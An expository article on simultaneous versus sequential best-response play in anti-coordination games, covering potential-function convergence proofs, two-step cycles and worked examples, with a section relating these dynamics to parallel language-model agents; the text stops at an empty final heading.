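# Simultaneous and sequential best-response play in anti-coordination games, and whether the results hold for AI agents

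## The game, the update rules and what it means to settle

In an anti-coordination game, an agent gains by choosing a different action from the agents it interacts with. The smallest such game has two agents and two options, A and B. Each agent earns 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Suppose both start on A, and then both update at the same time, each picking the option that would have earned the most against the other's last choice. Both switch to B, match again, and switch back to A, and they repeat this cycle forever without earning anything. If one agent moves first instead, it switches to B, the other sees this and has no reason to leave A, and play settles after a single move.

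Only the timing differs between the two runs. The endless alternation is also worse than chance, because two agents who ignored each other and flipped coins would differ half the time. Kun, Powers and Reyzin (2013), in *Anti-Coordination Games and Stable Graph Colorings*, give each player an expected payoff of 1/2 when both randomise this way, compared with 1 when they hold different options. The alternation also depends on the agents starting on the same option. If they had started on different options, each would already have been playing its best response, and revising together would have changed nothing.

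Such situations are common. Drivers want the road that other drivers avoid, but if they all read the same traffic report and move to the road that was empty ten minutes ago, the jam moves with them. Programs that send requests to a group of servers are better off using the one with the shortest queue. Nearby radio transmitters need different frequencies because they interfere with each other on the same one. Kun and colleagues mention miners deciding where to drill and employees deciding which skills to learn.

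Picking tasks from a shared list is another case, and AI agents now do this often. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 working on one program. When they got to compiling the Linux kernel, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes. This is a collision but not yet a cycle. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the documentation for a similar product feature, describes agents that each take the next free task, with a file lock for when two try to claim the same one.

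### The game on a graph

Games with more than two agents are usually set on a graph, with a vertex for each agent and an edge between any two agents that affect each other. Agents that share an edge are neighbours. Kun and colleagues define each agent's payoff as the number of neighbours whose action differs from its own. For example, an agent with five neighbours, three playing 0 and two playing 1, gets 3 by playing 1 and 2 by playing 0.

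Its best response is therefore 1. A best response is the action that gives an agent the highest payoff, given what the others are doing or last did. The agent treats their actions as fixed, ignoring how they might react. In the opening example, each agent knows what the other just did but wrongly assumes it will do the same again.

With two actions, an agent can find its best response by counting how many neighbours play each one. In *Networked Anti-Coordination Games Meet Graphical Dynamical Systems*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2023) give every agent a threshold: the agent plays 1 if and only if at least that many of its neighbours play 0. Under the payoff of Kun and colleagues, the threshold is about half the number of neighbours, with the exact value depending on how ties are treated. Other payoffs give different thresholds. Suppose actions 0 and 1 are servers, and server 1 is twice as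 fast. An agent on server 1 earns 2 for each neighbour on server 0, and an agent on server 0 earns 1 for each neighbour on server 1. If an agent has six neighbours and z of them use server 0, it earns 2z on server 1 and 6 − z on server 0. Server 1 is at least as good once z reaches 2, so the threshold is 2, compared with 3 if the servers were equally fast. Thresholds can vary from agent to agent. An agent with threshold 0 always plays 1, and an agent whose threshold exceeds its number of neighbours always plays 0.

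A state can be stable even if some agents would earn the same by switching. For example, suppose three agents are all neighbours of one another and have the simple payoff. With only two options, at least two agents must choose the same one, so the best they can do is split two against one. The lone agent earns 2. Each of the other two earns 1 and would still earn 1 after switching. No agent gains by switching, and this holds for all six possible splits. Kun and colleagues call such a state non-strict, and reserve "strict" for states in which every agent would lose by switching.

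A threshold determines which action the indifferent agents choose. With threshold 1 they choose 1, and play can settle only where two agents play 1 and one plays 0. With threshold 2 they choose 0, and play can settle only where one agent plays 1 and two play 0. Qiu and colleagues use the threshold to define an agent's preferences, so no agent is indifferent, and the states where nobody prefers to switch are exactly those where the rule switches nobody.

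### Equilibria and cycles

A state is the list of every agent's current action. An equilibrium (a pure Nash equilibrium, in game theory) is a state in which no agent gains by changing only its own action. It is a fixed point of the update rule, meaning that the rule leaves the state unchanged.

With two actions, n agents have only 2ⁿ possible states, so play must eventually revisit one. A rule without randomness always turns a given state into the same next state, so play then keeps repeating the same sequence of states, which is called a limit cycle. A fixed point is a limit cycle of length one, and the alternation between A,A and B,B is a two-step cycle. Counting states does not rule out much longer cycles, but a theorem shows that simultaneous play in these games never has one longer than two steps.

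Every game of the kind defined so far has an equilibrium, but equilibria are rare among the possible states. Qiu and colleagues generated 20,000 small games, each with 20 agents who had four neighbours on average, and checked all 2²⁰ (just over a million) states of each game. Every game had at least one equilibrium, and the average was 7.26. Play that starts at random will almost never start at an equilibrium, so it matters a good deal whether the agents can reach one.

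### Who moves when

*Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing* (Jaggard, Schapira and colleagues, 2015) describes timing with a schedule, which lists the agents that revise at each time step. The listed agents respond simultaneously to the same record of past play, while the rest keep their actions.

Under simultaneous (or synchronous) updating, every agent revises at every step, so each sees only the previous round's moves. Under sequential updating, the agents revise one after another in a fixed order, and each sees the moves already made. Asynchronous updating covers irregular timing, with agents revising alone or in overlapping groups. Jaggard and colleagues point out that game theorists often use "asynchronous" more loosely, for any play in which not everyone moves at every step, such as taking turns. Qiu and colleagues count one full pass through all the agents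 as a single sequential step, so that a step contains the same number of decisions under simultaneous and sequential updating.

Jaggard and colleagues require only that the schedule be fair, meaning that every agent gets infinitely many turns. Without this condition, play could stop changing simply because a dissatisfied agent never got to move. Play converges, or settles, if the state never changes after some step.

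The equilibria are the same whether agents revise simultaneously or in turn, and under either schedule play can come to rest only at an equilibrium. A state is an equilibrium when every agent's best response to the current actions is the action it already plays, so no agent changes its action there, however many revise at once. At any other state, at least one agent prefers to move. If all agents revise together, that agent moves immediately. If they revise in turn, the agents ahead of the first dissatisfied one keep their actions, so it still prefers to move when its turn comes, and it does.

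Qiu and colleagues state this for any graph, any thresholds and any order of moves. *Characterizing Oscillations in Heterogeneous Populations of Coordinators and Anticoordinators* (2022) gives the same reason for populations in which some agents want to match and others want to differ. One of its examples has the same equilibrium under both timings, with 31 agents on the first action, but its cycles depend on the timing. Simultaneous play has two two-step cycles, one alternating between 9 and 10 agents on the first action and the other between 16 and 19. Asynchronous play fluctuates over different ranges, and some agents who never switch in the cycle between 9 and 10 keep switching under asynchronous play.

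The argument assumes that an agent's choice depends only on the current actions, which Jaggard and colleagues call a historyless rule. An agent whose choice also depends on the time or on earlier actions might keep the same action for a while and then change it.

For agents who only best-respond, the timing of updates decides whether play reaches an equilibrium, and sometimes which one. In the two-agent game that starts on A,A, the agent who moves first ends up on B. On a graph with thresholds, sequential play always reaches an equilibrium, while simultaneous play either reaches one or enters a two-step cycle.

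### The same question for AI agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads a prompt, often containing other agents' recent outputs, and chooses the next action. Developers who run several of these in parallel can easily end up with simultaneous updating. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes an arrangement in which the program calls all agents concurrently and each agent's input contains the others' actions only up to the previous step. When the agents are copies of one model that predict each other and respond to the prediction, the paper describes them as agents that "collide, correct, and collide again". LangGraph, a general-purpose framework for building agent programs, can produce the same timing. It divides a run into "super-steps", and according to LangChain, the company behind it, agents that run in parallel share a super-step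 while agents that run in sequence get separate ones. The forum thread *Bypassing Langgraph SuperSteps with Sub-graph* explains that the framework applies all the writes from one super-step before it starts the next, so an agent cannot read in the shared state what a parallel agent is choosing at that moment. A developer may thus choose between the two timings by deciding how to connect the agents. Whether the agents then behave as the theory predicts depends on how closely a language model resembles a best responder, which only experiments can show.

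### Cycles, deadlocks and standoffs

Work on AI agents often uses "deadlock" for any failure to get anywhere, which blurs three different failures.

In a deadlock, nobody can proceed because each agent is waiting for something that another holds. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on the standard example, Edsger Dijkstra's Dining Philosophers problem from 1965. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five grab their left fork at once, each has one fork and can't eat until a neighbour puts one down. The plain anti-coordination game has no such deadlocks, because agents hold nothing that others need and each can switch whenever its turn comes.

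The agents in a two-step cycle are all free to act and do so constantly, a situation programmers call livelock. Oracle's Java tutorial describes threads (strands of a program that run side by side) that are "simply too busy responding to each other to resume work". It compares them to two people in a corridor who keep stepping aside in the same direction. In *LoopBench*, Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues (2025) put language-model agents in a very similar position. The agents form a ring and all choose colours at the same moment, each trying to avoid its neighbours' colours. Parsaee and colleagues call the resulting back-and-forth a deadlock, but it is a cycle because the agents keep changing colour.

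A standoff is different again, because every agent could act but all of them wait. Hasan and BusiReddyGari observed this in Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, in a turn-taking version of their test. They scored 60% of its 20 episodes as deadlocks, but in the action logs it chose to wait more often than the other models did, in long standoffs that lasted until the limit of 30 time steps. Their deadlock rate counts any episode that runs out of time before all the agents have eaten enough, so it doesn't distinguish agents that are stuck from agents that are only hesitating.

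A standoff can look like settled play because the state stops changing, but it is not an equilibrium if some agent would gain by acting. Concluding that a group of agents has settled therefore requires checking whether any agent would gain. Cycles and deadlocks also need different remedies. A cycle can break if some of its agents sit out a turn while the others move, but if all of them sit out every turn, the cycle becomes a standoff. Waiting does not resolve a deadlock, so some agent has to release a resource it holds.

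## Why play settles when agents move one at a time

Sequential play settles because every change of action lowers the potential, a single number that describes the whole state, and the potential cannot fall forever. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley set out the theory of potential games in 1996, for games in which a single function of the state rises whenever any agent improves its own payoff. This section uses the opposite sign, so play lowers the potential until it reaches a local minimum, which is not always the global minimum.

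The easiest case is the simple payoff, where an agent earns 1 for each neighbour playing the other action. Call an edge a conflict if both its ends play the same action. Suppose an agent has four neighbours, three playing its own action and one playing the other. It earns 1, and three of its edges are conflicts. If it switches, it earns 3, and only one of its edges is a conflict. Its payoff rises by 2, and the number of conflicts in the whole graph falls by 2, because the switch affects no other edges. Kun and colleagues use this count to prove that play settles. A graph with m edges has at most m conflicts, and each improving switch removes at least one, so play stops after at most m switches.

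Monderer and Shapley show that any run of improving moves in a finite potential game must end, because the potential falls with each move and play therefore never returns to an earlier state. For 20 agents with two actions each, this argument alone allows over a million moves. But if each agent has four neighbours, the graph has 40 edges, and counting conflicts limits play to 40 switches.

### Agents with thresholds

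The number of conflicts alone no longer works as a potential when agents have other payoffs. For example, the agent with six neighbours and a threshold of 2 is choosing between a slow server 0 and a fast server 1. If it is on server 0 with exactly two of its neighbours, it prefers to switch. Switching removes two conflicts and creates four, so the total rises.

Qiu and colleagues fix this by adding a term to the potential for each agent. An agent with d neighbours and threshold t plays 1 if at least t neighbours play 0, and plays 0 if at least d + 1 − t neighbours play 1. Its term is t when it plays 1 and d + 1 − t when it plays 0. Each edge adds 1 if its ends match and nothing if they differ. For the agent choosing a server, the term is 5 on the slow server and 2 on the fast one. Moving to the fast server adds two conflicts but lowers the agent's term by 3, so the potential falls by 1.

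The same thing happens at every change of action. Suppose an agent switches from 0 to 1 while z of its neighbours play 0. Before the switch, its own term is d + 1 − t and z of its edges are conflicts. After the switch, its own term is t, and the conflicts are with the d − z neighbours who play 1. Everything else stays as it was, so the potential changes by

[t + (d − z)] − [(d + 1 − t) + z] = 2(t − z) − 1.

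An agent switches from 0 to 1 only if z is at least t, so the change in the potential is −1 or lower. A switch from 1 to 0 reverses the sign and changes the potential by 2(z − t) + 1. An agent makes that switch only if z is at most t − 1, so this change is also −1 or lower. Each switch therefore lowers the potential by an odd number, and by more when the agent is further past its threshold.

The number of changes is limited by how far the potential can fall. Qiu and colleagues assume that every threshold lies between 1 and the agent's number of neighbours, so each agent's own term is at most its number of neighbours. Adding up the number of neighbours over all agents counts each edge twice, so the agents' terms total at most 2m. The edges add at most m more. The potential therefore stays between 0 and 3m, so at most 3m changes of action can occur. Each agent's own term is also at least 1,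 so with n agents the potential is at least n, and the bound tightens to 3m − n.

The threshold assumption excludes agents who always play 1 or always play 0. Such an agent changes its action at most once. Its own term is either 0 or d + 1, so including each such agent raises the bound of 3m by one and the tighter bound of 3m − n by two.

Play ends at an equilibrium because it can stop only there. If the agents move in a fixed order, at least one agent changes its action in every full pass before play settles, so play settles within 3m passes. Simulating sequential play is also a practical way to compute an equilibrium. Qiu and colleagues do this from any starting state, using on the order of m² operations. The resulting state is also an equilibrium for agents who move simultaneously.

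### A square of four agents

Four agents sit at the corners of a square. Each has two neighbours and a threshold of 1, so it plays 0 only if both neighbours play 1. An agent's own term is 2 when it plays 0 and 1 when it plays 1. The agents, listed in order round the square, start at (0,0,1,1) and move in that order.

Agent 1 has one neighbour on 0, so it switches to 1. Agent 2 now has both neighbours on 1 and keeps 0. Agent 3 still has one neighbour on 0 and keeps 1. Agent 4 has both neighbours on 1 and switches to 0. In the next pass, no agent switches.

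| State | Agents' terms | Conflicts | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,1,1) | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| (1,0,1,1) | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| (1,0,1,0) | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The two moves lower the potential in different ways. Agent 1's switch leaves the number of conflicts at 2, because the agent was indifferent under the simple payoff and its threshold broke the tie. Without the agents' terms, this move would not have changed the potential. Agent 4's switch raises its own term by 1 but removes two conflicts.

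Suppose play starts at (0,0,0,0), where the potential is 12, or 3m for a graph with four edges. Agent 1 has both neighbours on 0, one more than its threshold requires, and its switch to 1 lowers the potential by 3. Agents 2 and 3 then switch to 1, and agent 2 returns to 0 in the second pass. The potential goes from 12 to 9, 8, 7 and then 6, and play stops at (1,0,1,0) again. This takes four changes, and the upper bound is 3m − n = 8.

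The order of moves can still determine where play stops. If agent 2 moves first from (0,0,1,1), it switches to 1. Agent 1 then keeps 0, agent 3 switches to 0, and play ends at (0,1,0,1) instead.

### Irregular turns, and agents who want to match

The calculation requires each agent to move alone and see the current actions, but it does not depend on the order in which they move, so sequential updating is just one case it covers. Ramazi, Riehl and Cao (2016), in *Networks of conforming or nonconforming individuals tend to reach satisfactory decisions*, had already proved that play reaches an equilibrium when agents take turns irregularly, provided they are either all nonconformists, who drop an action once too many neighbours take it, or all conformists, who take an action once enough neighbours do. The result holds for any network and any distribution of thresholds. The proof also covers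 schedules in which agents sometimes move together.

Riehl, Ramazi and Cao (2017), in *Control of Asynchronous Imitation Dynamics on Networks*, spell out the assumptions of the group's framework for agents who move alone:

- Each agent has two actions and plays the same one against all its neighbours. It has its own payoff table and adds up what it earns from each neighbour.
- Influence is mutual: if one agent's action affects another, the reverse holds too.
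- One agent revises at a time, in no prescribed order, and every agent revises infinitely often.
- An indifferent agent follows a fixed rule. It always takes the first action, always takes the second, or always keeps the one it has.

The potential of Qiu and colleagues covers all of this for nonconformists. If agents keep their current action in a tie, some switches no longer happen, but each remaining switch still lowers the potential. The only change needed for conformists is to count the edges whose ends differ instead of those whose ends match. Suppose a conformist plays 1 when at least t neighbours play 1. If y neighbours do, its switch from 0 to 1 changes the potential by 2(t − y) − 1, the same expression as before with y in place of z.

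When turns are irregular, the bound on the number of changes does not limit the wait between them. If the only dissatisfied agent moves next after a thousand others, the state stays the same for a thousand turns and then changes.

The bound also depends on agents having just two actions, which ensures that every move lowers the potential by at least 1. If agents can choose any amount, improvements can become smaller and smaller. *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* (Misiak and Dziubiński, 2026) studies games of this kind, in which an agent does less when its neighbours do more, and finds several causes of slow convergence. In one, part of the network nearly settles while some neighbouring agents do nothing. Those agents then become active, so the nearly settled part has to adjust, and this can happen repeatedly.

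### Groups that mix conformists and nonconformists

Moving one at a time does not make play settle in matching pennies, a game between one conformist and one nonconformist. Suppose both start on 0. The conformist is content, and the nonconformist switches to 1. The conformist follows it to 1, the nonconformist goes back to 0, and the conformist follows again. After four moves they are back where they started, and each move raised the mover's payoff from 0 to 1. The game can have no potential, because a potential would have to fall with each of the four moves and still return to its original value. The game also has no equilibrium, because one of the two agents is dissatisfied in every state.

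The argument fails for the edge between the two agents. The nonconformist's moves lower the potential only if the edge counts when its ends match, while the conformist's moves lower it only if the edge counts when its ends differ. Renaming one agent's actions does not help, because the two agents then simply swap types.

One-sided influence causes the same trouble even if every agent wants to differ. Kun and colleagues give the example of three agents in a ring, each of whom cares only about differing from the next. With two actions and an odd number of agents, at least one agent always matches the agent it is trying to avoid. Kun and colleagues also show how to make an agent want to match a target, by having it differ from a go-between that wants to differ from the target. Replacing the conformist's link in matching pennies with a go-between produces the ring of three.

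Larger mixed groups sometimes settle, depending on small details of the network. *Equilibria and learning dynamics in mixed network coordination/anti-coordination games* (Arditti, Como and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with five conformists, who match the majority of their neighbours, and one nonconformist, who does the opposite. The network has an equilibrium in which the conformists agree and the nonconformist opposes them. Removing one edge between two conformists produces a different equilibrium, in which one conformist sides with the nonconformist. Removing a second edge leaves no equilibrium. Another network in the paper, with nine conformists and one nonconformist, has two equilibria, but play never reaches either if four particular conformists start with action 1 and four others with action 0.

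Arditti and colleagues also show that, with majority thresholds, an equilibrium exists if every conformist has at least half of its links to other conformists. If all the conformists play the same action, none of them gains by switching, whatever the nonconformists do. The nonconformists then play an ordinary anti-coordination game among themselves, with thresholds shifted by their conformist neighbours, and this game has an equilibrium by the potential argument.

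Under a further condition, some sequence of single moves leads from any starting state to an equilibrium in which the conformists agree. The condition is that however the conformists divide into two camps, at least one of them wants to switch, even if all its nonconformist neighbours choose the same action as its current camp. A potential gives a stronger guarantee, because it makes every sequence of improving moves end.

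A chase like the one in matching pennies can also occur in a much larger group. *Characterizing Oscillations in Heterogeneous Populations of Coordinators and Anticoordinators* follows 11 nonconformists and 31 conformists who each respond to the number of others playing A. When nine agents are playing A, a nonconformist who accepts up to nine others on A joins them. A conformist who needs at least ten others on A then joins too. The nonconformist now sees ten others and leaves. The conformist then sees only nine others and leaves too. Over a longer run, nine of the 42 agents keep switching, and the number on A varies between 7 and 12. *From Discrete to Continuous Binary Best-Response Dynamics* (2023) finds that such fluctuations almost surely vanish as the population grows, so they matter most in small groups.

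Nobody knows a fast general test for whether a mixed network has an equilibrium. The problem is NP-hard, which means a fast method for solving it in all cases would also give fast methods for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Kun and colleagues prove the same hardness result for one-sided influence, for any number of actions from two up.

Ramazi and colleagues name imitation as another possible source of cycles. An agent that copies its highest-earning neighbour is not best-responding, so the potential need not fall when it moves. Agents that count their own last action among the actions to avoid can also keep switching when they move one at a time. *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations* (Sakhaei, Maleki and Ramazi, 2022) gives an example with three such agents.

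### How good the final state is

An equilibrium may still contain many conflicts. With the simple payoff, each agent in equilibrium differs from at least half of its neighbours, since otherwise it would gain by switching, so at least half of all edges are free of conflict. This guarantee is modest, because agents choosing by coin flip would also avoid conflict on half of the edges on average.

Kun and colleagues measure the loss by the price of anarchy, the highest total payoff in any state divided by the total payoff in the worst equilibrium. With k actions it is at most k/(k − 1), which is 2 for two actions. Their example that reaches 2 is the square in the state (0,0,1,1). Each agent matches one neighbour and differs from the other, so it earns 1 and would still earn 1 after switching. The total payoff is 4, compared with 8 at (1,0,1,0). If agents move only when they strictly gain, play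 stays at (0,0,1,1). In the worked example, the threshold made indifferent agents choose 1, which was enough to bring play to a state without conflicts.

Even with tie-breaking, play can settle while avoidable conflicts remain. For example, eight agents could sit at the corners of a cube, linked by its 12 edges. The agents on the top face alternate between 0 and 1, and each agent on the bottom face makes the same choice as the one above it. Every agent then differs from its two neighbours on the same face and matches its third neighbour. It earns 2 and would earn only 1 if it switched, so no agent is indifferent or has a reason to move. The four edges between the faces are conflicts. All four would disappear if the whole bottom face switched at once, but agents who move one at a time, and only to improve their own payoffs, cannot make that change.

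With the simple payoff, finding the best state is the maximum-cut problem from computer science, which asks for a division of a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. Those edges are the ones without conflicts, and the total payoff is twice their number. A maximum cut is always an equilibrium, because if an agent could gain by switching, its switch would enlarge the cut. Maximum cut is NP-hard, so although the agents reach some equilibrium within m switches, they have no known fast way to reach the best one on every graph. Sequential play amounts to a standard approximate method for the problem, which starts from any division and moves one vertex at a time for as long as the cut grows.

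A strict equilibrium, in which every agent would lose by switching, is not always the best one for the group. In one graph from Kun and colleagues, a strict equilibrium has a total payoff of 40, while the maximum of 42 occurs at an equilibrium where some agents would lose nothing by switching. Some graphs have no strict equilibrium, such as one with three agents who are all neighbours, and deciding whether a graph has one is also NP-hard.

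## Why simultaneous play ends in an equilibrium or a two-step cycle

When all agents revise at once, play on a finite graph always ends in an equilibrium or a two-step cycle. The proof uses a potential that compares two consecutive rounds, because the potential used for sequential play can rise when several agents switch together.

### How simultaneous moves cancel

In the two-agent game that starts on A,A, either agent could remove the conflict by switching, but when both switch, they match again.

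The same thing happens on any edge whose ends switch together, because each agent calculates the effect of its own move assuming that its neighbours don't switch. If the ends are in conflict and both switch, the conflict remains, but each agent has counted it as removed, so the sum of their separate effects is too low by 2. If the ends differ and both switch, each agent has counted a new conflict that never appears, so the sum is too high by 2.

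In the square of four agents with threshold 1, play from (0,0,1,1) shows how large the error can get. Every agent has exactly one neighbour on 0, so all four choose 1. Only agents 1 and 2 switch, and either switch alone would lower the potential from 8 to 7. Because they share an edge, switching together leaves it at 8. At (1,1,1,1) no agent has a neighbour on 0, so all four choose 0. Each switch alone would lower the potential by 1, but together they raise it from 8 to 12. At (0,0,0,0) all four choose 1 again, so play alternates between (1,1,1,1) and (0,0,0,0) forever.

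Qiu and colleagues write that synchronous anti-coordination games "are not potential games". This is true of the simultaneous process, but the payoffs are the same whether agents move simultaneously or sequentially. The potential used for sequential play still exists, and it still falls whenever one agent improves its payoff alone, but it need not fall when many agents move in the same round.

### Where the result comes from

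The two-step result predates its use in game theory. Goles and Olivos proved it in 1980 for majority play, in which every agent adopts the most common action among its neighbours (Out and Zehmakan, 2021, *Majority Vote in Social Networks*). *(Biased) Majority Rule Cellular Automata* (2017) credits Poljak and Sura with an independent proof. The theorem covers a large class of rules in which agents give one another weights, provided that any two neighbours give each other equal weight.

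Anti-coordination and majority play are nearly the same process. Suppose every agent has an odd number of neighbours, so that ties never occur, and always picks the action that fewer of them chose last. If we swap the names of the two actions in every second round, every agent follows the majority under the new names. A group that has settled on one action under majority play therefore corresponds to a group of anti-coordinating agents who all switch actions together in every round.

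In *On Threshold Models over Finite Networks*, Adam, Dahleh and Ozdaglar (2012) used game theory to prove that cycles have at most two states when agents with any mix of thresholds want to match their neighbours. They then extended the proof to agents who want to differ. According to Qiu and colleagues, there was still no good limit on how long simultaneous anti-coordination takes to reach an equilibrium or a two-state cycle. They derive one from their two-round potential, using an argument inspired by a book by Goles and Martinez on coordination.

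### A potential that spans two rounds

Take a state C, the state C′ that follows it, and the state C″ after that. Write C(u) for the action of agent u in state C, either 0 or 1. An agent with d neighbours and threshold t plays 0 when at least q = d + 1 − t of its neighbours play 1. Qiu and colleagues assign to the pair C, C′ the number

P = Σ over edges uv of [C(u)C′(v) + C(v)C′(u)] − Σ over agents u of [C(u) + C′(u)] × (q(u) − ½).

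An edge adds 1 if its first end plays 1 in the earlier round and its second end plays 1 in the later round. It adds another 1 if the same holds with the ends swapped. An agent subtracts q − ½ for each of these rounds in which it plays 1.

One round later, the pair is C′, C″. Since C′ belongs to both pairs, only agents whose actions differ between C and C″ can change the potential. Suppose s of an agent's neighbours play 1 in C′.

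- If the agent played 0 in C and plays 1 in C″, its edges add s and its own term subtracts q − ½. It chose 1 in response to C′, so s is at most q − 1. The net change is −½ or lower.
- If it played 1 in C and plays 0 in C″, its edges lose s and its own term gives back q − ½. It chose 0 in response to C′, so s is at least q. The net change is again −½ or lower.

These changes add up, however many agents are involved, because the formula never multiplies two actions from the same round. The old potential lacked this property because it compared the actions at the two ends of an edge in the same state, so the effect of one agent's switch depended on whether its neighbour was switching too.

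The two-round potential therefore falls by at least ½ in every round until C″ equals C. From then on the state repeats every second round, because each state determines the next. Play is at an equilibrium if C′ also equals C, and in a two-step cycle otherwise.

To bound the time this takes, Qiu and colleagues again assume that every threshold lies between 1 and the agent's number of neighbours. The potential of a network with n agents and m edges then lies between −4m + n and 0. It can fall by ½ at most 8m − 2n times, so play reaches its final state or cycle within 8m − 2n rounds.

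Every agent in the square has q = 2, so it subtracts 1½ for each round in which it plays 1. The table compares the two potentials. The two-round value in each row covers that state and the next.

| Round | State | Old potential | Two-round potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0,1,1) | 8 | −5 |
| 1 | (1,1,1,1) | 8 | −6 |
| 2 | (0,0,0,0) | 12 | −6 |
| 3 | (1,1,1,1) | 8 | −6 |

The potential falls from −5 to −6 because agents 3 and 4 play 1 in round 0 and 0 in round 2, and each of these changes lowers it by ½. After that, every agent does what it did two rounds earlier and the potential stays at −6, while the old potential keeps moving between 8 and 12.

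### Two copies of every agent

The result also follows from applying the sequential proof to a larger graph. This graph has two copies of every agent, an even one and an odd one, each with the agent's own threshold. Wherever two agents are neighbours, an edge joins the even copy of each to the odd copy of the other. No edge joins two even copies or two odd copies.

The even copies start with the actions of round 0 and the odd copies with those of round 1. When all the even copies revise, they respond to their neighbours' actions in round 1, so they end up with the actions of round 2. The odd copies then respond to the actions of round 2 and end up with those of round 3, and so on. Updating the two layers in turn therefore reproduces simultaneous play among the original agents.

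No two even copies are neighbours, and neither are any two odd copies, so the copies in each layer can revise together or one after another with the same result. Play on the doubled graph is therefore sequential play, and it settles. Once it has, the state no longer changes from one even round to the next, or from one odd round to the next. The original agents are at an equilibrium if the two layers hold the same actions, and otherwise they alternate between the two layers' actions.

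Adam and colleagues published this construction under the name "bipartite-expansion" and describe it as a way to turn parallel decisions into a sequential process. "Bipartite" means that the vertices fall into two groups and every edge runs between the groups. In their full proof, they first attach small trees of agents with constant actions, so that every threshold becomes a simple majority, and then count the edges whose two ends take different actions. For agents who want to differ, they reverse every action in one layer, which turns differing into matching. Neither the trees nor the reversal is necessary here, because the potential from the sequential proof already handles agents who want to differ, whatever their thresholds.

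The two proofs are closely related because, when a copy switches, the old potential of the doubled graph changes by exactly twice as much as the two-round potential of the original graph. The doubled graph also gives a slightly lower limit on the number of rounds. Sequential play allows at most 3m − n changes of action, so the doubled graph, which has twice as many agents and edges, allows at most 6m − 2n. At least one copy changes in every round until the state starts to repeat, so play reaches its final state or cycle within 6m − 2n rounds. For the square, this lowers the limit from 24 rounds to 16.

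*Majority Dynamics and the Retention of Information* (2013) likewise uses one argument for both timings, but for majority play. It concludes that each agent's opinion eventually stops changing if agents update at separate times, and either stops changing or alternates between two values if they all update together.

### Two equilibria out of step

The square is itself bipartite, since agents 1 and 3 are neighbours only of agents 2 and 4, so its doubled graph splits into two separate squares. One contains the even copies of agents 1 and 3 and the odd copies of agents 2 and 4, and the other contains the remaining copies. *Borda Aggregation Dynamics of Preference Orderings on Networks* (2026) describes the same decoupling for agents who rank several options, and uses it to help explain why cycles of even length are common on such networks.

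From (0,0,1,1), the first of these squares settles at (0,1,0,1) and the second at (1,0,1,0), both equilibria with no conflicts. In even rounds, the original agents 1 and 3 take their actions from the first equilibrium and agents 2 and 4 take theirs from the second, so all four play 0. In odd rounds, the two pairs swap equilibria and all four play 1. Because each agent's action always comes from a different equilibrium than its neighbours' actions, each earns 0 in every round under the simple payoff, compared with 2 at either equilibrium.

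In the square, simultaneous play reaches an equilibrium from 6 of the 16 possible starting states and ends in a two-step cycle from the other 10. Sequential play reaches an equilibrium from all 16.

### Cycles that involve only some of the agents

Adam and colleagues point out that in a two-step cycle, each agent either keeps the same action throughout or switches every round. A connected graph can contain both kinds of agent.

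Four agents in a line, all with threshold 1, enter a two-step cycle if they start at (0,1,0,0). Agent 2 always has a neighbour on 0, namely agent 1, so it keeps playing 1. Agent 1's only neighbour is agent 2, so it keeps playing 0. Agents 3 and 4 start on the same action and switch together at every step. The next state is therefore (0,1,1,1), the one after that is (0,1,0,0) again, and the cycle repeats forever.

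*Fixed Points and 2-Cycles of Synchronous Dynamic Coloring Processes on Trees* (Turau, 2022) describes the structure of such cycles on trees, which are connected graphs without loops. Under Turau's rule, each agent takes the action that is less common among its neighbours and keeps its current action in a tie. Every two-step cycle then divides the tree into smaller trees, in each of which either all agents switch every round or none ever switch.

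The number of agents on each action can hide a partial cycle. It may barely change if only a few agents are switching, and it may not change at all if equally many switch in each direction. To tell whether a group has settled, an observer has to compare each agent's action with its action in the previous round. Comparing actions two rounds apart doesn't help, because agents in a two-step cycle return to the same action every two rounds.

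### How quickly play reaches its final state or cycle

In simulations, simultaneous play reaches an equilibrium or a two-step cycle far faster than the proofs guarantee. Qiu and colleagues used three computer-generated networks and three real social networks. For each network, they drew 200 sets of random thresholds and ran each set from 2,500 random starts, making 500,000 runs per network. The table gives the results for agents who respond only to their neighbours.

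| Network | Agents | Edges | Average rounds | Limit of 8m − 2n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | 10,000 | 90,000 | 12.71 | 700,000 |
| Scale-free | 10,000 | 97,219 | 11.66 | 757,752 |
| Random | 10,000 | 99,562 | 12.71 | 776,496 |
| astroph | 17,903 | 196,972 | 13.72 | 1,539,970 |
| google+ | 23,613 | 39,182 | 7.05 | 266,230 |
| Deezer | 28,281 | 92,752 | 12.29 | 685,454 |

The longest of these three million runs took 24 rounds. The average time also hardly changed when Qiu and colleagues varied the average number of neighbours from 5 to 100 on random networks of 10,000 agents.

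The limit is so high because it allows for the slowest possible fall in the potential, with only one agent per round acting differently from two rounds before. In the density simulations, an average of 544 agents per round did so before play converged. Each of them lowers the potential by at least ½, so the potential fell by at least 272 per round on average.

Play takes much longer on some graphs. Out and Zehmakan cite a 1986 result by Poljak and Turzík that majority play needs at most on the order of m rounds, and a 2013 result by Frischknecht and colleagues that it can take nearly that many on some graphs. Such cases require special graphs and starting states. From random starts, researchers widely expect the number of rounds to grow only like a power of log n, though they have proved this only for some classes of graphs.

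Qiu and colleagues count a simulation run as converged once it reaches either an equilibrium or a two-step cycle, even if thousands of agents keep switching forever. Their averages therefore show how soon the pattern of play becomes permanent, but not how many runs ended at an equilibrium.

### How often play ends at an equilibrium

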